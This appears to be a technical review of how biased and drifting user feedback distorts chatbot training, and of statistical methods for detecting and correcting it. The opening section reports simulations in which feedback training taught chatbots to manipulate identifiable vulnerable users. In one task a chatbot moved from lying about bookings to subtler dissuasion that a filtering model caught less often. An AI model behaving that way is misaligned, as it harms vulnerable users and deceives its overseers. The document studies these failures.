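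Training can teach a chatbot to give vulnerable users harmful encouragement even when they are rare, if it can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Harmful encouragement scores +1 with them and −1 with everyone else, and good advice scores the reverse. A chatbot that must treat everyone alike averages 0.96 by giving good advice and −0.96 by giving harmful encouragement, so it gives good advice. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can average the maximum of 1 by giving harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and good advice to the rest. Training therefore rewards it for identifying the vulnerable users, whether or not it is told that they are gullible. In the experiments, the result held when the researchers removed that information but left other differences between the groups.

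The experiment varied the ratings vulnerable users gave but not how often they gave them. In a real feedback log, reporting bias could give these users more influence. If 2% of users are vulnerable and rate answers ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 17% of the ratings.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer could have concluded that it had worked.

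The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The other model was worse at spotting this than at spotting the lies.

### How far to trust the simulations

The simulations show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. Williams and colleagues chose the users' weaknesses and wrote the situations that would expose them. They call one of their settings unrealistic because users in it enjoy the results of a harmful decision and then rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that the concern still holds if a small minority of real users behave roughly like the simulated ones. They also cite a separate study with human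 evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of vulnerable users.

*PRISM-X* (2026) gives more reason to be careful about simulated users. It compared chatbots' conversations with real people to their conversations with simulated people. The chatbots were more sycophantic than the real people but less sycophantic than the simulated ones. Real people and chatbots also increased each other's sycophancy from one message to the next, whereas chatbots became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so.

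This could bias a simulation in either direction. Simulated users who are too agreeable may reward bad answers that real people would reject, which would exaggerate the danger. A simulation without mutual escalation may instead understate what happens in long conversations. Williams and colleagues mostly used one or two exchanges because their training was unstable over longer ones. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a chatbot in training can also exploit the simulator's quirks, such as its tendency to agree with the chatbot's mistakes. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. But the simulator would only be as realistic as its data on real users, and people who rarely appear in feedback logs would be the hardest to imitate.

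### Combining the designs

Each study lacks something that another has. Meta's live test randomly assigned real users, so it can show that training on hearts caused more hearts, but it did not measure whether users were better off. OpenAI saw a failure among real users but had no comparison version that differed only in the thumbs reward. Williams and colleagues defined in advance which answers were harmful, so they could see when users approved of harmful answers, but those users were simulated.

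In a stronger experiment, researchers would train two versions of a model that differ only in whether thumbs ratings are part of the reward, and randomly assign consenting users to them. They would have to measure the outcome with something other than reactions, such as expert checks of a random sample of conversations or interviews with users some weeks later. They would also need to stop the trial if users were harmed.

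Such an experiment could still miss the harm that the simulations predict if it reported only an average. Suppose 20,000 people take part, split evenly into two groups, and 2% of them are vulnerable. Training on thumbs ratings raises the share of vulnerable people with a bad outcome from 5% to 15% and has no effect on anyone else. The overall share then rises from 5% to 5.2%, too small a change to distinguish from chance with 10,000 people in each group. The difference would probably be clear among the 400 vulnerable people, but only if the researchers had identified them before the trial began.

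## Detecting reporting bias and drift in proxy labels

A trial like that takes months, and in the meantime a developer has to decide which ratings to trust. Faster tests can show whether rating errors are larger for some groups or topics than for others, and whether the errors have changed since the last check.

### Comparing ratings with a reference sample

The most direct test uses a reference sample drawn from all the chatbot's answers, including those nobody rated. For each group and topic, the developer compares the share of good answers in the sample with the share of thumbs-up in the ratings. In the earlier two-group example, this would show that approval was 36 percentage points too low for group A (44% when 80% of answers were good) and correct for group B.

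Suppose the developer wants to detect a ten-point gap in quality between two groups, such as 80% good answers against 70%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290,$$

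where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. If clicks are so numerous that approval itself has little random error, the same 290 cases will also detect a ten-point difference in how far the ratings are off.

Detecting smaller gaps or breaking the data down further takes many more judgements. Detecting a five-point gap (80% against 75%) takes about 1,090 cases per group. Looking for ten-point gaps in each of ten topics takes 5,800 judgements, and ten tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5% largely solves that problem but raises the total to nearly 10,000 judgements.

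The reference sample also gives an estimate of the complaint ratio $k$, which is the true odds divided by the observed odds. If 80% of 290 answers to group A are good, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which puts $k$ between roughly 4 and 7. This range shows that these users rate bad answers far more readily than good ones, but it is too wide for an exact correction. Experts may also be stricter than users, as Google's safety experts were, so the developer has to decide whose judgement defines a good answer before calling the difference a bias.

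In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) recommend this comparison for checking their method of correcting approval figures. They also suggest a check that needs no reference sample. The developer weights each topic's approval by its share of all chats, then splits the topics more finely and recalculates. If the overall figure changes noticeably, rating habits probably vary within the broad topics. A stable figure is weak reassurance, because splitting the topics would hardly change it even if every topic had a complaint ratio of 5.

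### When equal averages hide a bias

As with the customers who judged poor service leniently, equal average ratings can hide unequal quality. In this invented example, everyone rates every answer they receive:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are good | 50% | 80% |
| Approval of good answers | 90% | 80% |
| Approval of bad answers | 50% | 30% |
| Overall approval | 70% | 70% |

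Group A gets much worse answers, but its users are more lenient, so average approval is the same across groups. To find the difference in leniency, the developer has to compare approval among answers of equal quality. Exam designers do something similar when they check whether students of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of answering a question correctly. If the chances differ, the question has differential item functioning.

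When several people score the same work, a statistical model can separate its quality from the strictness of whoever scored it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the usual one, the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k.$$

For chatbots, $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ the difficulty of the criterion (accuracy may be harder to satisfy than politeness), $\lambda$ the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of the step up to score $k$. Suppose the other terms add up to 1. A rater with severity 0 then chooses the higher of two neighbouring scores 73% of the time, and a rater with severity 1 does so 50% of the time. The model also works for AI judges, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people and to language models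 that scored the same kind of summaries.

A rater who is equally strict with everyone does little harm, because the statistical model can subtract the strictness. Bias arises when a rater's severity depends on whose work is being rated. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most such models exclude this possibility by giving each rater one severity for all subjects. A developer could instead allow each rater two severities, one for answers in standard English and one for answers in dialect, and test whether they differ by more than chance. If every rater marks dialect down equally, however, their shared prejudice may appear in the model's estimates as lower quality. Detecting that would take matched pairs, as in a paired audit.

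Ordinary chatbot logs are unsuitable for this analysis because only one user can rate each answer, so the developer can't tell whether a low rating reflects a strict user or a poor answer. The developer would need a panel in which people from every group rate a shared set of answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to judgements of hate speech, adds a condition from the Rasch tradition that the data must fit the model before anyone relies on the resulting scale.

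### Tracing a score back to its labels

If a reward model favours long or flattering answers, the developer may want to find the labels responsible. An influence function estimates how the model's error on a small, trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use the formula

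$$I(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient for label $i$, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase its loss on that label fastest. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient for the trusted set. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

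To test the method, Min and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour the more sycophantic answer. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen intact one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%.

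They also ran the method on the original dataset, with a trusted set of short, helpful answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the rest ties, so a developer should check flagged labels before deleting them.

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but detection fell to 62% when the trusted set came from a different dataset. The choice of trusted set also determines what counts as a bias, so a developer could benefit from drawing one from a group that the ratings serve badly. Trying several sets takes little extra time, since Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to prepare 100,000 labels but only 92 seconds to score them afterwards. The method cannot reveal a bias caused by people who gave no feedback, because they left no labels to trace.

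### Audits that compare groups or places

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose an audit for choosing between possible labels. It measures how hard each group's records are for a model to learn. They tested it on the health-cost case:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of Black and white patients, here 1,024 in total.
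2. Choose a label, such as total costs, and select the patients it puts at high risk.
3. For each race, train a network to compress the patients' records and rebuild them, and record how its error falls as the number of patients grows.
4. Convert each curve into an estimate of the number of patients needed, on a scale where one unit means twice as many.
5. Compare the two numbers, then repeat with the next label.

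If a label means the same thing in both groups, learning which people it selects should be about equally hard in each. When the label was total costs, the gap in difficulty between Black and white patients was 0.47, equivalent to needing about 39% more patients from one group than from the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

This fits the earlier evidence that costs are the worse label, though the researchers knew which label to suspect. Two groups can also be equally hard to learn when one is sicker than the other. In a national health survey, the audit found gaps even for death within one year and within five, which hardly depends on reporting habits. A gap can therefore reflect real differences between groups, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not identify the cause.

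In the Mexico City study, Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues flagged the 5% of areas, 53 in all, whose crime records differed most from those of similar areas. The five areas with the highest scores all had fewer recorded crimes than expected. Part of Milpa Alta, for example, had 33 when 60 were expected. The researchers warn that such differences do not prove that reports are missing.

Small samples may explain part of the pattern. The study left out areas with fewer than 30 records, and the top five areas had between 32 and 45. Each area's profile includes the share of its crimes in each hour of the day. With 33 crimes, about a quarter of the 24 hours would be empty even if crimes were equally likely at any hour. Areas with few records will therefore tend to look unusual whatever their residents report, and so will chatbot topics with few ratings. This could be tested by repeatedly drawing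 33 crimes at random from similar areas and seeing how unusual those samples look.

### What can drift

Approval can rise or fall over time while the quality of answers to any given request stays the same:

| What changes | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | People ask for more images and less code | Compare the mix of topics |
| Who reports | New users click more often than old ones | Compare the raters' groups and sign-up dates |
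| How readily they report | The company redesigns the thumbs-down button | Repeat the reference sample |
| Raters' standards | A curt answer that used to pass now fails | Have raters judge old answers again |

ChatGPT's users and their requests have changed quickly. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that, among active users with classifiable names, the share with typically masculine first names fell from about 80% in the first few months after launch to 48% in June 2025. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and technical help from 12% to about 5%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

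Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total in a year, mainly because existing users changed their habits rather than because new users brought different requests. A developer who tracked only long-standing users' ratings would still have been comparing ratings of different kinds of requests.

A redesign of the feedback interface can suddenly change how readily people report. Morandi and Viswanathan's method relies on assumptions about users' clicking habits, and they expect these assumptions to hold from one model to the next only while the interface stays the same. Suppose 80% of answers are good and $k$ is 2, so approval is 67%. If the company moves the thumbs-down into a menu and half of the people who would have clicked it no longer do, $k$ falls to 1 and approval rises to 80%.

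Raters' standards may shift within minutes. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed continuous scores that 50 people gave to AI agents learning simple games. They suggest that people reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to reach its goal. They support this with plots in which one person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. The plots do not show when the person gave each score, so carelessness could explain some of the variation. To reduce the effect of shifting standards, they compare only scores from the same five seconds and treat small differences as ties.

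People may also widen a category when examples of it become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became less common, participants called more purple dots blue. Raters looking for unsafe chatbot answers might do the same. Suppose unsafe answers fall from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, and another 100 are borderline. If raters used to mark 10% of the borderline answers unsafe and now mark 40%, the recorded number falls from 110 to 60, a drop of 45% when the true drop is 80%.

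Rarity can also make people narrow a category instead of widening it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people typically say "yes" less often when a target is rare, but that the effect can reverse depending on whether they are told after each case if they were right. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, rarity made people more reluctant to report disease when they got such feedback. Without it, they became slightly more willing to report disease, but the change was not statistically significant. Chatbot raters seldom find out whether they were right, so they are more likely to widen a category than narrow it, though the effect may be small.

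### Monitoring for drift

Morandi and Viswanathan propose three automatic alarms, though they have not tested how often these would miss a change or go off for no reason. One compares the mix of topics in two periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the shares of topic $c$ in the two periods and $M_c$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

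The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common. The suggested threshold is 0.05.

ChatGPT's figures can be used to test the proposed alarm. Besides the changes above, practical guidance stayed at 29%, multimedia rose from 2% to 7%, and the remaining topics rose from 7% to 11%. The divergence over the whole year is 0.043, too low to trigger the alarm even though technical help lost more than half its share. Dividing the chats into finer topics would give a higher figure. But the alarm compares each batch of chats with the one before, and if the change had been spread evenly over twelve months, each month's divergence would have been less than a hundredth of the annual one. A developer should therefore also compare each batch with a fixed starting point.

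A rise in the share of chats that fit no existing topic triggers another alarm, because it may mean that a new topic has appeared. A high share is not a warning in itself, since the clustering in Morandi and Viswanathan's own experiment left out 49% of the prompts.

The remaining alarm looks for a changed approval rate within a topic. Suppose a topic has 10,000 chats a month, and ratings go from 160 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down to 160 of each. Two explanations fit these counts equally well:

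| | Month 1 | Month 2 if people complain more | Month 2 if quality fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Good answers rated ($r_+$) | 2% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Bad answers rated ($r_-$) | 4% | 8% | 4.8% |
| Complaint ratio ($k$) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Thumbs up and down | 160 and 80 | 160 and 160 | 160 and 160 |
| Approval | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The alarm uses a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the ratings fit one hypothesis than another. Here it compares a separate approval rate for each month with a single rate for both. With $u$ thumbs-up and $d$ thumbs-down in each month, and all approval rates equally likely beforehand, it is

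$$\text{BF} = \frac{B(u_1+1,\,d_1+1)\; B(u_2+1,\,d_2+1)}{B(u_1+u_2+1,\; d_1+d_2+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software can calculate. The alarm goes off above 10, and these counts give about 260. In a topic with a tenth as many ratings, the same change in approval gives 0.7, which slightly favours no change at all. Small topics therefore need longer periods.

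Even a factor of 260 shows only that approval has changed. A developer might have measured quality once, calculated that $k$ was 2 and kept using that figure. They would then multiply the new observed odds of 1 by 2 and conclude that only 67% of answers were good, a fall of 13 points. But if the only change was that users had become twice as likely to complain, quality would not have fallen at all.

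Repeating the reference sample can show whether the answers got worse or $k$ changed. If 80% of the answers are still good, the true odds are still 4 while the observed odds have dropped from 2 to 1, so $k$ must have doubled. With about 170 randomly chosen answers in each month, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of good answers from 80% to 67%. A larger sample would also give a better estimate of the new $k$.

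The judges' standards may also drift. To check for this, the developer can mix some of last month's answers into the new sample without telling the judges which are old. If the old answers now get lower marks, the judges have become stricter, and the developer should allow for this before comparing the months.

### Giving old labels less weight

Instead of looking for drift, a developer can train as though it were happening. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. Their version, NS-DPO (for "non-stationary"), gives older comparisons less weight. It minimises

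$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\left[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}\right], \qquad h_i = \tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(b_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_i)}\right).$$

In comparison $i$, a person preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $b_i$. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original chatbot gives it, and $\tau$ is a constant. The expression in square brackets is the reward model's penalty from before, with $h_i$ in place of the difference in scores. The weight in front is new and depends on the present time $T$, the label's time $t_i$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels ten steps older have 0.60 and labels fifty steps older have 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

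Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a small Llama 2 model with simulated drift. In one test, the preferred answers to survey questions moved gradually from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences correctly in more than 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. In other tests, the source of the labels switched abruptly from one automatic scorer to another. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch changed most preferences and came late, leaving few up-to-date labels. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the change from it barely helped.

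NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO in a test with 10,000 comparisons and no drift. Discounting still loses information in principle. With 100 equally large time steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, the weighted data are about as informative as 39 steps of unweighted data. The loss may not matter with 10,000 comparisons, but a topic with 50 would be left with the equivalent of about 19. A lower $\gamma$ also slowed training in a simpler simulation.

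For simplified models, Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far NS-DPO falls short of the best possible result. The limit shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ if preferences stay fixed. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data with NS-DPO, compared with 4 times for standard methods. These limits describe the worst case, so actual results can be better.

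Choosing $\gamma$ is harder in practice than in some of the tests. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, the researchers calculated it from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. In others, they used a fixed value of 0.95. An exact choice may not be necessary, since final accuracy in the simpler simulation was similar for values from 0.5 to 0.97.

NS-DPO also assumes that the newest labels are the best guide to what people want now, which is reasonable if preferences have changed. But if a redesigned page has changed which users respond when asked to compare two replies, discounting old labels will make the chatbot learn the new distortion faster. The developer should then give the newest labels less weight until a fresh reference sample shows how they relate to quality.

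## Tests of methods for correcting biased feedback

Developers can adjust biased ratings instead of discarding them. Statisticians have several methods of adjusting for missing answers, and some researchers have adapted these to chatbots. Each method relies on an assumption about why some people don't leave ratings, which developers can seldom check using the ratings alone.

### Giving rare ratings more weight

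Inverse-propensity weighting counts each rating in proportion to how unlikely it was. The propensity is the chance that an answer gets a rating, so a rating from a topic where users rate one answer in 50 counts 50 times. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 chats about coding and 1,000 about medicine:

| | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90% | 60% |
| Answers rated | 10% | 2% |
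| Ratings | 90 up, 10 down | 12 up, 8 down |
| Weight of each rating | 10 | 50 |
| Weighted ratings | 900 up, 100 down | 600 up, 400 down |

Raw approval is 85% (102 of 120 ratings) because most of the ratings come from coding. Weighted approval is 75%, the true share of good answers.

The method works here because users in each topic rate good and bad answers equally often, and it fails if they don't. In the earlier example of two groups of users, group A gave 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down although 80% of its answers were good. If all 36 ratings get the same weight, approval stays at 44%. A weight of 50 for each thumbs-up and 10 for each thumbs-down would give the correct 80%, but the developer would already have to know $r_+$ and $r_-$ to choose those weights.

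Weighting can also rebalance training data. In the earlier example, where one of two equally large groups supplied 80% of the comparisons, counting the other group's choices four times removes the imbalance. But it also adds noise. With 4,000 choices from the first group and 1,000 from the second, the weighted data are about as informative as 3,200 equally weighted choices.

Users tend to rate answers they feel strongly about, so Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, weight the ratings to correct for this when training reward models. They report improvements of 33% and 49% on two safety benchmarks. The weights can correct for an answer that provokes all its readers into rating it more often, but not for one that only dissatisfied readers rate.

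### Adding a model of the missing ratings

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts how good each answer is. The estimate of the share of good answers is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat e(x_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr)\right].$$

$\hat m(x_i)$ is the predicted chance that answer $i$ is good, $\hat e(x_i)$ is the estimated chance that it gets a rating, and $R_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. The first term uses the predictions for every answer, and the second uses the rated answers to correct for errors in those predictions.

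Suppose a crude model predicts 80% for both topics in the table. Rated coding answers are 10 points better than predicted and rated medical answers 20 points worse, so the corrected figures are 90% and 60%, which average 75%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero in each topic, so the wrong weights would not have changed the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

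This protection is weaker when users are more likely to rate bad answers, because both parts would then be wrong for the same reason. A model trained on group A's ratings would predict 44%, and weights based on topic or group would not change that figure.

### When the log records only success

Data on copying is harder to correct than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because a log of copies contains no negative ratings. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. The simplest solution is to assume that every good answer has the same chance $c$ of being copied. If $c$ is 10% and users copy one kind of answer 6% of the time, 60% of those answers are good. The developer can still rank answers correctly without knowing $c$.

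*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the assumption that all positive cases are equally likely to be labeled as very strong, and proposes letting the chance of a label depend on some of a case's recorded characteristics. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of a sick person whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on income and the severity of symptoms. If the developer knows how the chance of a label varies, the correction is straightforward. Otherwise, it requires more assumptions.

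If users' readiness to copy depends only on the topic, an answer they copy 6% of the time is twice as likely to be good as one on the same topic that they copy 3% of the time. If the answers are on different topics, the difference could come from quality or from copying habits. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that allowing for selection bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the selection worked. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than an unbiased estimate.

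### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues claim an unbiased estimate for their method, ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model on copying and similar behaviour. It sorts answers into four groups according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act:

| Group | User liked it | User inclined to act | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
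| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

If the user copied an answer, it certainly belongs to the first group. For the rest, the method uses two estimators, which are small neural networks that take the same language model's representation of the prompt and answer as input. One estimates $p$, the chance that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates $t$, the chance that the user was inclined to act.

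Suppose the estimates for an uncopied answer are $p = 60\%$ and $t = 50\%$. Before looking at the log, the chances of the three uncopied groups are 20% (negative and active), 30% (positive and passive) and 20% (negative and passive). These add up to 70%, so the chance that the user liked this uncopied answer is 30/70, or 43%. ImplicitRM trains the first estimator as though the answer were 43% good and 57% bad, updates the second in the same way, and repeats both steps with the new estimates.

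Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets in which every answer already had a quality or safety label. They hid the labels, simulated which answers users would copy, trained reward models on the copies and compared the predictions with the hidden labels. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explained:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
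|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (no copy counts as bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, weighting explained less than half as much as no correction did. The doubly robust method did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. According to the researchers, this happened because the methods are designed for real negative ratings and, in this test, had to treat every uncopied answer as bad. Weighting then gave some wrong labels more influence.

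ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ throughout, though several other methods had a smaller average error on HelpSteer. Its advantage over no correction was largest when users rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good answers and 0.10 when they copied 90%. Real feedback can be much rarer than in these tests. Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers.

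### Testing the theorem

The theorem that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But the log shows only how often users copy an answer, which is the product $pt$, so the method faces the same identifiability problem when it estimates $p$ and $t$ separately.

A short calculation shows what happens if it starts from the wrong ones. Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 30% of the time, and the estimates satisfy $pt = 0.3$. The new training label for $p$ is, on average,

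$$pt \times 1 + (1-pt)\times\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt} = pt + p - pt = p.$$

The update returns whatever value of $p$ went in:

| Starting $p$ | Starting $t$ | Uncopied answers treated as good | Updated $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 43% | 60% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

All three rows fit the log equally well. Swapping the two estimators also leaves the training objective unchanged, so the objective can't determine which one measures satisfaction. The theorem is correct, but a developer would have to solve the problem already to meet its condition.

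ImplicitRM probably did so well partly because the simulation was easy. Wang and colleagues made the chance of acting depend only on whether the answer was good, then randomly hid or restored copies until the intended share of good answers had one. Bad answers never produce a copy, so their chance of acting didn't affect the data. Every good answer was therefore equally likely to produce a copy, which is the simplest assumption. The test left out the difference that motivates the paper, which is that people copy factual answers but not conversation.

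When the researchers also froze the second estimator, $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219. They take this as evidence that the readiness to act varies between answers, but it could equally mean that the estimator was frozen at the wrong rate.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. On one safety benchmark, an AI judge rated 93% of a small Qwen model's answers safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% after training without correction. The simulated users copied only the less harmful answers. In the LMSYS logs, however, real people often praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules, so a reward model that recovered their preferences perfectly would have trained the chatbot to break more of those rules.

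### Using what is known about clicking habits

Morandi and Viswanathan start from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and estimate the share of good answers. They group chats into topics and write down how the counts in each topic arise. If topic $c$ has $n_c$ chats, the number of ratings $m_c$ and the number of thumbs-up $y_c$ follow

$$m_c \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(n_c,\; q_c r_{+,c} + (1-q_c)\,r_{-,c}\bigr), \qquad y_c \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(m_c,\; \frac{q_c r_{+,c}}{q_c r_{+,c} + (1-q_c)\,r_{-,c}}\right).$$

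Two counts cannot determine three unknowns, so the model also uses priors, which are statements of what values seem plausible before looking at the data. One prior centres $r_+$ on 7% and the other centres the complaint ratio $k$ on 2.5. Both are loose, and values of $k$ from 1.4 to 4.6 lie within one standard deviation. The quality of answers, $q_c$, has no informative prior, because the model's estimate might then simply repeat that prior.

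To test the method, they took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it 7 or more out of 10. They then simulated who would rate, with clicks that were always honest. In each topic users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, and $k$ was between 1 and 10. The true share of good answers was 62%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval | 26% | – |
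| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Bayesian model with $k = 1$ | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Bayesian model with the same $r_+$ and $r_-$ in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Bayesian model with rates that vary by topic, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Bayesian model with rates that vary by topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Weighting closed only a third of the gap because it corrected for differences between topics but not for users being more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. Two of the Bayesian models gave precise but wrong estimates. A standard check of fit would not have revealed the error in the model with $k = 1$, because that model predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the one with informed priors.

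Morandi and Viswanathan ran the simulation 50 times. The informed model's interval contained the true share every time, while the interval from the model with $k = 1$ never did. But the true share was 62% in all 50 runs, so a method that gave an interval of 40% to 80% regardless of the data would also have succeeded every time. A harder test would vary the quality of the answers as well as the users' habits.

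The intervals were also wide, typically spanning 40 percentage points. Accurately judging about 23 randomly chosen answers would give an interval of the same width without any assumption about who clicks.

### Where the priors come from

The informed priors closely match the simulation. The simulated $r_+$ averages 7%, the same value as in the prior, and the simulated $k$ has a median of 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. According to the paper, the default for $r_+$ was calibrated on data from the simulator. The test therefore shows that the method works for someone who already has a good idea of how users behave.

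When users rated good and bad answers equally often, the informed model was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that was not there. Raw approval was off by 2.5 points and weighting by 0.2. The researchers did not test values of $k$ below 1, to which their prior gives a probability of only about 6%. But $k$ was about 0.04 on eBay, where dissatisfied buyers mostly left no feedback.

A developer might be able to choose better priors for a particular product by estimating both quantities from its feedback, but the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on the quality of the answers as well as on $k$. The paper includes this caveat in a later section, although according to its abstract both quantities can be read off any feedback channel without knowing the quality of the answers.

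In the paper's worked example, 5% of a product's answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. The odds formula then gives a $k$ of 2 if half the answers are good, 8 if 80% are good and 0.9 if 30% are good. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half are good and centring the prior at 2.

This is close to circular, because the shortcut sets $k$ to whatever value makes the corrected approval 50%. The correction multiplies the observed odds of approval by $k$. The observed odds here are 0.5, so a $k$ of 2 gives odds of 1, or 50% approval. Any other pair of counts would also give 50%. The full model is less rigid, since it treats $k$ as uncertain and lets it vary by topic, but its estimate will still lean towards the assumed 50%.

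Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the prior is wide enough to cover any quality between 30% and 70%, but a good chatbot could easily be outside that range. In their opening example, a product has 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%, which implies a $k$ of about 9.5. The shortcut would have given 1.9.

### Trying several assumptions

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) use Bayesian measurement models that treat the target as an unobserved quantity and describe how it produces the proxy label. When the data cannot determine part of that description and outside knowledge is limited, they advise developers to try a range of priors and report how the predictions change. They present this as a central use of such models.

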